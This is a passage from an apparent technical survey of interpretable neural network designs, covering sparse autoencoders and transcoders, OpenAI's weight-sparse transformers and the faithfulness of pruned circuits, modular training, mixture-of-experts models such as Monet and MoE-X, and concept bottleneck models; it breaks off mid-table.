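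Larger autoencoders have smaller errors, but the error may not shrink to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted their GPT-4 results with a formula that includes a minimum error. The formula implies that an autoencoder with 32 features active at a time would leave about 20 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained, even with an unlimited total number of features. They suggest that the activations may contain noise or other structure that sparse features can't describe. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

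### Replacing every feedforward layer

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder predicts a feedforward layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's computation with sparse features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) classes both as interpretable replacement networks, which researchers study as a proxy for the model.

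In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the feedforward layers of an 18-layer model at once with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. With 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens.

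The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7 percent even with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token. These errors can accumulate in the replacement model because errors in earlier layers change the inputs to later ones.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measure the error at each layer and add it back as an unexplained term. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because of this correction. In one of their examples, about 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt through readable features, and the other 39 percent came from error terms. The method also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them, so it can't show why the model moved information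 from one token to another.

Even the readable part is too large to read in full, because a short prompt can produce millions of connections between features. The researchers usually cut the number of features and other nodes by a factor of 10, which lowers the explained share of behaviour by about 20 percent. The result describes only one prompt, and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) identifies interference between the weights that connect features as a central obstacle to describing the model more generally.

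### The right output from a different computation

A small rise in loss doesn't guarantee that a sparse copy has found the features the model uses. Researchers can rarely check this, because they don't know the true features of an ordinary model. Korznikov and colleagues used a sparse model whose neurons serve as the known features, and trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one of its layers. Both had as many features as the layer had neurons, with the same number active.

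The autoencoder left only 3.8 percent of the variation in the layer's output unexplained, and an exact solution existed. Yet the average similarity between a true neuron's output direction and the closest feature was only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder, which had to reproduce the layer's computation, left 1 percent unexplained and reached an average similarity of 0.709. This requirement evidently helped it find the right features, but it still didn't recover them all accurately.

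Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model's computation because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose computation is known, that they can replace a chain of steps with several one-step shortcuts that give the same answer. Common penalties for using too many features can encourage this. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case in a language model completing the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". When they gave each layer its own transcoder, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to strengthen one another over several layers. They did not see this in the cross-layer version.

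They also compared the two models' mechanisms by changing features in the replacement model and making the corresponding changes in the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. They therefore treat the description of how the model processes a prompt as a set of hypotheses and test the important steps on the original model. The sparse replacement model doesn't reduce performance for users, but an overseer who relies on it has to run these tests for each behaviour and still can't interpret what the error terms contain.

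## Language models with sparse weights

Leo Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI released *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* in November 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Such a neuron can't easily spread one concept over many numbers in the residual stream, which should discourage superposition. In the sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, few neurons fire, but each one that does still takes input from every number in the residual stream and adds something to every number in it.

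### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. Training goes as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary dense network and update its weights to predict the next token of Python code.
2. After every update, keep the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.
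3. Over the first half of training, gradually reduce the share of weights kept from all of them to the target.
4. Train at the target for the remaining steps. A weight at zero can return if an update makes it large enough.

In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also limited activations, keeping about a quarter of them at each point in the network. They left one part dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow any other. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

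The training text was fairly easy. OpenAI's models generated all of it, and 10 billion of its 35 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive code. The researchers hoped this would make interesting circuits appear in small models, but they didn't test how much it helped.

### Counting the edges of a circuit

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different syntax to add to each.

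They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

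The search, called pruning, leaves the model's weights alone:

1. Give every node a switch. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training text, whatever the current input.
2. Train the switches to minimise (loss on the task) + (a price) × (number of nodes left on).
3. Find the smallest number of nodes that brings the task loss down to 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent on the correct token.
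4. Count the edges between the remaining nodes, and take the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

A sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with a similar pretraining loss, and the ratio was similar at other target losses. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit made performance on the task collapse.

Part of the 16-fold difference follows from the definition of an edge. In a dense matrix, every input node connects to every output node, so ten input nodes and ten output nodes have 100 edges between them, even if most of the weights hardly matter. A sparse matrix has few edges between the same nodes. The edge count is still relevant because a reader has to check that a small weight is unimportant before ignoring it. However, the count doesn't measure whether the remaining nodes mean anything.

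### How a model closes a string

The researchers therefore interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day's work for each. The simplest, for closing a string, has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron produces a signal for any opening quotation mark. A second neuron produces a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to decide which earlier token to attend to. The last token sends this head the same query whatever the text, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark.
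3. The head copies the second signal from the opening mark to the last token.
4. A positive signal there makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative signal makes a single mark more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opening mark has an attention score of 5 and ten other tokens have scores of 0. The softmax gives the opening mark 94 percent of the attention. If the second signal is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for other tokens, the last token receives 0.94 or −0.94. A person can work through the whole calculation on paper, which makes this one behaviour simulatable in Lipton's sense.

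The explanation covers the model's behavior on the task better than its behavior elsewhere. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connecting the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. On ordinary code, only some of the circuit's nodes keep a single meaning. The researchers also tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147, so a constant accounts for about 82 percent of what the query contributes.

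The second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. The researchers expected this method to fail on long lists. For example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a nested list from a flat one. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the circuit treats the list as flat.

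The unpruned model made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused the sparse model to close a flat list with two brackets. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than a low edge count, because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

The bracket circuit is much harder to separate from its surroundings. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They only partly explained the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. They also chose these three circuits because they looked simple, so the circuits for the other 17 tasks are probably less readable.

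### More weights in total, the same number in use

At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant reduces both circuit size and loss.

For example, a model might have 100 million weights, of which 1 million are nonzero. Making its layers four times as wide gives it four times as many neurons and 16 times as many weights, or 1.6 billion. If only 1 million weights are still nonzero, each neuron has on average a quarter as many connections, which makes it easier to interpret. The loss can also fall, because the wider model can represent everything the narrower one could and has many more options for which weights are nonzero.

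Longer training, by contrast, lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers also couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses larger networks with milder sparsity. Its models predict steps in mathematical proofs and have 416 million parameters, with at most 90 percent of the weights at zero. At 90 percent, a neuron keeps about 100 times as many connections as it would in an equally wide model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

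### A compute multiplier of 100 to 1,000

The OpenAI researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. The multiplier for Korznikov and colleagues' feedforward layers was about four.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most language models run, can't easily save compute by skipping multiplications by zero. Their fastest circuits, called Tensor Cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights has about 33 nonzero entries out of 32,768. Unless the nonzero weights cluster, hardly any blocks are completely empty, so the chip has to process nearly all of them.

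The GPU's general-purpose circuits can skip individual zeros, but they are much slower than its Tensor Cores. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. In principle, skipping zeros would be faster once fewer than about 6 percent of the weights were nonzero. In the researchers' tests, it was faster only below 1 percent. Tensor Cores also have a mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this can at most double their speed.

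After each update, the training program keeps only the largest weights. It has to calculate a change for every weight, including the zeros, because any of them might now be among the largest. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and training went worse when the researchers discarded most of these. Starting from a dense network helps the model learn, but much of the training then happens before the network is very sparse.

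Some of the extra compute is due to the training method, not to sparsity itself. Many neurons stop firing during training, and a better method might revive them. The researchers also think faster software is possible. However, even a chip designed for sparse models would need wiring to send each weight separately to the circuit that uses it, which would take up space that a dense chip could use for arithmetic. The multiplier can therefore fall, but the researchers consider it impossible for this kind of model to match the hardware efficiency of a dense one.

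They conclude that developers are unlikely ever to train frontier models this way. When announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao said they aim to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. If the multiplier stayed the same at that scale, training such a model would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense one. Its value would be scientific, since researchers could look in frontier models for the patterns they had found in it.

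### Bridges to a dense model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests getting around the inefficiency either by finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. The researchers made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model to follow the calculations of a dense one, with connections they call bridges before every attention and feedforward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back.

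In addition to ordinary next-token prediction, the training has three goals:

1. Each bridge should predict one model's activations accurately from the other's.
2. If a calculation starts in the dense model and crosses a bridge to finish in the sparse one, the output should match the dense model's.
3. If it starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one, the output should again match the dense model's.

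A model with four attention and four feedforward layers has 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations of sparse and dense layers. Training uses only the combinations that switch between sparse and dense once.

The researchers then changed one channel of the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in a four-layer dense model. When they changed the channel for quotation marks from "double" to "single", the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark rose steeply. They also changed a channel that distinguishes lines beginning with "while" from lines beginning with "return". This made the dense model more likely to end the line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

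The sparse model can evidently help locate these two features in the dense model. The tests don't show that the dense model processes them in the same steps as the sparse model does, and the researchers picked both channels by hand. A bridged model also requires sparse training. To limit the compute, the researchers propose training one only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal.

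Other researchers have tried to make a trained model sparse without training a second one. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each coordinate between A and B then works like a neuron with few inputs and outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices of GPT-2 Small with such products, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights. After some fine-tuning, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

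These token counts leave out GPT-2's original training, so the saving applies only when a dense model already exists. About 68 percent of the weights in the models compared here were zero, which made them far less sparse than OpenAI's. The two methods gave circuits of broadly similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the sparsely trained model did almost no harm, so those circuits were not necessary for the behaviour.

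Attention may be easier to simplify after training than the weights. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) kept only about 0.4 percent of the attention connections in models of up to 7 billion parameters without raising the pretraining loss. Because these connections link tokens rather than neurons, removing most of them makes it easier to see where information comes from, but each layer still processes that information with dense weights.

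### Circuits that work differently from the model

Pruning looks for a small set of nodes that gives the right answers when everything else is switched off. With thousands of nodes to choose from, it may find a set that works even though the complete model uses a different method. This happened repeatedly in a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program that Jacob Drori published in February 2026.

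Drori trained sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks. On the two tasks that involved choosing the right pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one, as OpenAI had found. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

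He then pruned a model on a nonsense version of a pronoun task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size gave some indication of which behaviour was genuine. But a researcher who saw only the 30-node circuit might conclude that the model had learned a rule it never uses.

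In another test, the prompts resembled "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", to which the right continuation is "him". During pruning, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second name. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent on such prompts, so it must mostly have used something like the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender prompts.

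Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to male names in the complete model but to female names in a pruned circuit. In another circuit, pruning had removed everything that directed an attention head to the name, and the circuit compensated by using only nodes that were barely active on other words.

Normalisation layers can artificially strengthen a pruned circuit's signal. Suppose 20 nodes in the complete model each add 1 to the signal for the right answer, and normalisation divides their total by 100, the overall size of the activations, giving 0.2. If pruning leaves two of these nodes and the overall size falls to 5, the signal doubles to 0.4, even though the circuit has only a tenth of the original evidence. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. On same-gender prompts, these circuits did better than the earlier ones in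 his larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this correction isn't sufficient.

The OpenAI researchers acknowledged that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. They argued, however, that replacing a node with its average was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unusual activations should harm performance more often than they help. That is reasonable for nodes deleted at random, but pruning searches for the deletions that help most. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) likewise warns that setting nodes to zero or to their average can produce circuits that reflect compensation rather than the normal mechanism.

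Drori's results don't apply exactly to OpenAI's circuits, because he set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. He also stressed that his results are evidence of a problem with the pruning method, and that they are little guide to whether sparse training is promising. The criticism applies less to the bracket circuit's predictions, because the researchers confirmed them on the complete model. The 16-fold difference is less certain, because nobody has shown that it persists when the circuits have to work in the same way as the model.

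A stricter pruning method could rule out some known forms of cheating. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) applies such a method to an image model. The method requires a circuit to reproduce the complete model's decision rather than the correct answer, and it prevents normalisation from amplifying the circuit's signal more than it would in the complete model.

### Reading one weight at a time

Another approach avoids pruning altogether. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when each individual weight matters across the kind of text on which the model trained. For a sample of nonzero weights in the feedforward layers, they did the following:

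1. Set the weight to zero, and record how much the loss rises and which tokens are most affected.
2. Have a language model write about 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function.
3. Restore the weight only where a rule holds, and then only where it doesn't. A good rule undoes at least 75 percent of the damage in the first case and at most 25 percent in the second.
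4. Reject rules that hold for more than half of all tokens, and test the best remaining rule on new text.

The rule for one weight in OpenAI's model is that the current token is "import" or "from". Removing the weight raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at those two tokens reversed the entire increase, while restoring it everywhere else reversed none of it.

The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that have a successful rule. The stricter test requires a reliably high average score over ten more text samples.

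| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which matches the easier test. Under the stricter test, the percentages are lower for every model, but the sparse models' advantage is larger.

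Drori's two models have the same architecture, so their unexplained weights can be compared. About 98 percent of the sparse model's weights are zero. Out of every 10,000 weights, about 200 are nonzero, and 19 of those have a reliable rule while 181 don't. The dense model has 150 with a rule and 9,850 without. The sparse model therefore has about 54 times fewer unexplained weights, almost entirely because fewer of its weights are nonzero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't match the two models for loss, so this is not a comparison at equal performance.

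A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't describe what the weight does. In OpenAI's model, one neuron responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine input weights sort numbers into groups, such as those with one, two or three digits, but don't explain what the model does with this information. On the other hand, the rules can only refer to nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to a meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, would fail the test even if it had a simple explanation. Pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the stricter test.

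## Networks divided into modules

Explaining a network one weight or neuron at a time is slow, even when each explanation is short. Modules would give researchers larger parts to study. Suppose any two of 100 neurons can affect each other, which makes 4,950 pairs to check. If the neurons form ten groups of ten with no connections between groups, there are only 450 pairs to check, and a researcher can study each group alone. In practice, some connections between groups remain, so the benefit depends on how weak they are.

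To divide a network into modules, some researchers penalise connections between its distant parts and let modules form during training. Others build the network from many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each input to only a few of them.

### A penalty on long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced the penalty as brain-inspired modular training. With ordinary weight penalties, shuffling the neurons of a layer along with their connections changes neither the output nor the penalty, so nothing in training brings related neurons together. Liu and colleagues gave every neuron a position and penalized longer connections more. The trained networks formed modules on many simple tasks, such as computing short formulas.

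Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning and measured what it costs. They place the layers one unit apart and spread each layer's neurons evenly over a width of one unit. The penalty is

λ × sum over all connections of ln((d − 0.95) × |w| + 1),

where w is a connection's weight, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The length runs from 1 for a straight connection to about 1.41 for the longest diagonal. With a weight of 1, the straight connection adds 0.05 and the longest one 0.38, nearly eight times as much. The logarithm also favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. Leaving distance aside, two weights of 1 add 1.39, while a single weight of 2 adds 1.10.

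Training goes as follows:

1. Train the policy with PPO, and phase in the penalty after a fifth of the training.
2. At regular intervals, take the ten neurons in each layer with the largest total weight. Swap each with whichever neuron in its layer lowers the penalty most. The connections move with the neurons, so the policy stays the same.
3. Delete weights smaller than 1 percent of the largest in their layer.
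4. Remove the penalty and continue training, which recovers some of the lost return.

The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Their inputs were the coordinates of the objects relative to the agent, and the return equals the share of successful episodes. The table compares the results when modules emerged to the results of training without the penalty.

| Task | Return lost | Parameters removed |
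|---|---|---|
| Go to the correct one of two keys, 4 by 4 grid | 0.8% | 89% |
| Reach a goal among three moving obstacles, 4 by 4 grid | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| The same in three dimensions, 3 by 3 by 2 grid | 12.5% | 96.5% |

Training also took 17 percent longer. The penalty divides the network into modules and also removes about nine-tenths of its parameters, so these losses come from both modularity and sparsity.

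Performance may drop more on the obstacle tasks because each module handles movement along one axis. An obstacle one column to the right is dangerous only if it is also in the agent's row, so the policy has to combine two coordinates, which fully separate modules can't do. As Soligo and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the networks relied more on the position of the goal and less on the obstacles, until they used only the goal. The loss of performance therefore probably depends on whether the task separates into parts. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which used other methods to encourage clusters in simple networks, reports little loss of accuracy.

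### Testing what a module does

Soligo and colleagues find modules with an algorithm that groups strongly connected neurons. They score a module's isolation as the share of its total connection weight that stays inside it. A high score does not necessarily mean that the module has a particular function. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes networks trained on random data with nothing to learn. Deleting weights made these networks more clustered, but no more clustered than a random network with the same distribution of weights.

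Soligo and colleagues therefore also grouped the neurons by which ones are active together, and compared the two groupings. At the weakest penalty, isolation averaged 0.78 out of 1, but agreement between the groupings was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. At the strongest penalty, isolation averaged 0.95 and agreement was 0.83.

They then changed the weights of one module at a time and watched the agent over 10,000 episodes. In one three-dimensional policy, setting all of a module's weights to −50 cut forward and backward moves from 36 to 6 percent of actions. The module includes the outputs for those moves, and large negative weights there make the moves less likely whatever the module computes, which probably explains part of the drop.

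Reversing the sign of every weight in a module is more informative. In one key-finding policy, up and down moves ended in success 37 times for every failure. After the researchers reversed the module for that axis, there were 103 failures for every success. This is good evidence that the module controls the direction of movement along an axis that a person can name.

It is less clear that the other modules keep working normally. Soligo and colleagues point out that disabling a module doesn't increase the share of actions that end in failure, but the agents wander with a module disabled. When they disabled the forward-and-backward module, failures fell from 9 to 2 percent of actions, but the share of episodes that ended in failure rose from 23 to 60 percent. The action counts imply that the average episode grew from fewer than 3 steps to about 25.

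They also trained a policy for Pong. The game has only one axis of movement, and the network formed only one module. After being cut from 435 parameters to 37, the network still won every game. With so few connections left, it was easy to see that the policy relied on the opponent's paddle, the same flaw that Delfosse and colleagues had found by reading a tree. Policies trained without that input could also win every game.

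All these networks are tiny, and their inputs already have names. Nobody has shown that the penalty would divide a language model into parts that people could name as easily.

### Why ordinary experts are hard to read

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feedforward layer with several smaller networks and a router. The router scores the experts for each token, keeps the best few and adds up their outputs:

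output = sum over the chosen experts of (router's weight) × (expert's output).

A mixture-of-experts layer that runs 2 of its 8 experts for each token uses a quarter of its weights on that token. Developers adopted this design to save computation rather than to make models readable.

A mixture-of-experts layer could still make a network easier to interpret. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) show in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that such a layer is mathematically equivalent to one very wide layer in which most neurons are off. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, that design made neurons easier to interpret. But each expert is usually a dense network, whose neurons can have several meanings. The router is trained to lower the loss and, as Gao and colleagues note, to spread tokens evenly over the experts, so it doesn't necessarily sort them by meaning.

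When there are few experts, they also have to cover every subject between them. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), one of 32 experts in an image model handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. Experts became steadily more specialised as their number rose to 1,024. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found no expert in OLMoE, an open language model, that specialised in any of 14 academic subjects. They counted an expert as specialised if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly for one subject as for any other.

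The neurons inside an expert may be easier to interpret than the expert as a whole. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well simple classifiers, called probes, could detect a concept from a few neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often did nearly as well as a larger group, while in dense models single neurons often did poorly. This suggests that ordinary routing already reduces superposition. However, an expert layer usually has more neurons in total, so a search for the best neuron has more candidates.

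### Choosing a fair baseline

In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek's R1, the number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes, and the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs. A comparison with a dense model can match either number, and the choice can change whether the mixture-of-experts model performs better or worse than the dense one.

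OLMoE has 1.3 billion active parameters and 6.9 billion in total. After training on 100 billion tokens, it averaged 50.2 percent on the eight benchmarks that Park and colleagues used. Their dense models, trained on the same number of tokens, averaged 48.4 percent at 1.3 billion parameters and 52.0 percent at 3.8 billion. OLMoE therefore beats a dense model with the same number of active parameters, but loses to one with little more than half its total parameters. (The training data differed, so the comparison is approximate.)

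### Monet and its 262,144 experts

Monet, designed by Park and colleagues, gives every layer 262,144 experts. Storing them separately would take far too much memory, so Monet stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and each of the 512 × 512 combinations counts as an expert. Its parameter count therefore grows with the square root of the number of experts.

The model calculates every half for every token and then discards the results that the router didn't choose. Unlike an ordinary mixture of experts, it doesn't save computation by skipping experts, so a dense model with the same total number of parameters is a reasonable baseline. The table gives average scores on the eight benchmarks, in percent, with zero and with five worked examples in the prompt. It shows the better of two ways of splitting the experts.

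| Parameters (dense / Monet) | Dense, no examples | Monet, no examples | Dense, five examples | Monet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 46.3 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 48.4 | 47.8 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 52.0 | 51.1 | 56.7 | 55.0 |

Monet scores 0.6 to 1.7 points lower than the dense models despite having 8 to 10 percent more parameters. Guessing would average about 32 percent on these multiple-choice tests, so Monet keeps roughly 93 to 96 percent of the dense models' advantage over guessing. The other way of splitting the experts scores 1.7 to 3.2 points lower than the dense models.

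Park and colleagues judged interpretability by reading examples and deleting experts. One expert responds to the names of American states, and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". But a label can overstate how interpretable an expert is. The expert labelled "Bay Areas" responds to "Water" in seven of its ten examples, mostly in the names of public water agencies, and to "Bay" in only three.

The deletion test removed the experts that specialised in one subject and measured accuracy in all 14 subjects. Accuracy in the chosen subject fell by an average of 2.7 points, with drops ranging from 5.5 points in chemistry to less than 1 in law. Accuracy in other subjects changed little. A Monet model of this size scores only about 10 points above guessing on these subjects, so the deleted experts accounted for perhaps a quarter of that margin. The rest must come from experts that the selection rule missed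 or from other parts of the model.

Programming languages separated more cleanly. In a version trained on code, deleting the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 points, and the share for other languages by an average of 1.1 points. Deleting the JavaScript experts lowered the JavaScript share by only 9.1 points. These tests show that some experts matter mainly for a category the researchers chose beforehand. They don't show what a typical expert does, and Park and colleagues left systematically scoring expert descriptions to future work.

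### MoE-X and the chessboard

Yang and colleagues made such a comparison using chess, where the true state of the board is known. They trained eight-layer models to predict the next character in records of games, then checked whether neurons represented facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". There are 768 such facts, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. They used two scores, each with a maximum of 1. Coverage is the average accuracy of the neurons that best detect each fact. Reconstruction measures how well one can rebuild the board using only neurons that are right at least 95 percent of the time when they signal a fact.

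MoE-X has 8 experts per layer and runs 2 of them. It changes the ordinary design in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, and its router gives priority to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. The router estimates this number from the average and spread of each expert's weights to avoid running every expert. If it estimates that 16 percent of one expert's 2,048 neurons would be active and 2 percent of another's, it gives priority to the second.

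| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary experts (Switch) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Monet, more readable version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

All the models have about the same loss and the same number of active parameters. Monet scores below the dense model on both measures of interpretability. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't act independently because they share halves. The test also looks for facts about single squares, so it might miss experts that represent something else about the game.

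MoE-X's advantage comes largely from starting with the weights of a trained dense model, copied into its experts. When Yang and colleagues trained it from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model that they had trained for longer. The dense model in the table didn't get this extra training, so the equal losses may hide a small drop in performance. Of the two design changes, ReLU helped more, raising the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829, while the new router added only 0.011.

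The number of neurons matters too. MoE-X has 16,384 neurons per layer, but only a quarter of them can fire at once. In a preliminary experiment, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, above MoE-X's 0.428. The dense model had about half as many feedforward parameters in total but used twice as many at once. The two results come from separate experiments, but they suggest that a wider dense layer might do as well as MoE-X if memory were the limit.

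The published comparison on ordinary text is between models that differ in both active and total parameters. The small MoE-X has 180 million active parameters and, calculated from its layer dimensions, about 520 million in total. Its perplexity on web text is 19.4, compared with 22.8 for a dense model of 124 million parameters. Yang and colleagues also trained a dense model of 354 million parameters, which reached 17.2. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a perplexity of about 20.6 at 180 million parameters, so at equal active parameters MoE-X's advantage falls from 3.4 points to about 1.2. The larger dense model has a lower perplexity than MoE-X with fewer total parameters.

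MoE-X and Switch, which uses ordinary experts, match in both sizes, so comparing them isolates how the changes made for readability affect performance. On web text, MoE-X's perplexity is 6 percent higher than Switch's in the small model and 4 percent lower in the medium one. Results on three other collections of text are also mixed, so the changes don't consistently worsen performance.

Yang and colleagues scored the text models' interpretability using neuron descriptions written by a language model, much as Korznikov and colleagues did. The small MoE-X scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on the small dense model, and the medium MoE-X scored higher. Replacing the dense model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised its perplexity from 22.8 to 31.6, a step MoE-X does not need.

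Tests with people are rare. Swamy et al. (2025), in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts*, sorted a model's inputs by topic and gave each topic its own subnetwork. Because the modules start from recognisable topics, nobody has to guess their names after training. In a study, 56 teachers found the model's explanations more useful and easier to act on than those of other interpretable models. Its performance was comparable with that of models that aren't interpretable. Gao and colleagues warn that in language models that form their own modules, modularity and sparsity don't reliably indicate what a person can understand, and that most of the designs have been tried only at small or moderate scale.

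## Language models that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model scores its input on a list of concepts that people have named in advance, then predicts from those scores, usually by a simple weighted sum. When a network forms its own modules, by contrast, researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does. The SCoBots that play Atari games from named objects work similarly to concept bottlenecks, but text has no obvious list of objects.

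Suppose an insurer wants to know whether its customer is liable for a car accident. A hypothetical model scores a description of the accident on three concepts. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, and a positive total means "liable".

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer broke a traffic rule | 3.0 | +1 | +3.0 |
| The other driver broke a traffic rule | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
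| The other driver tried to avoid the collision | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

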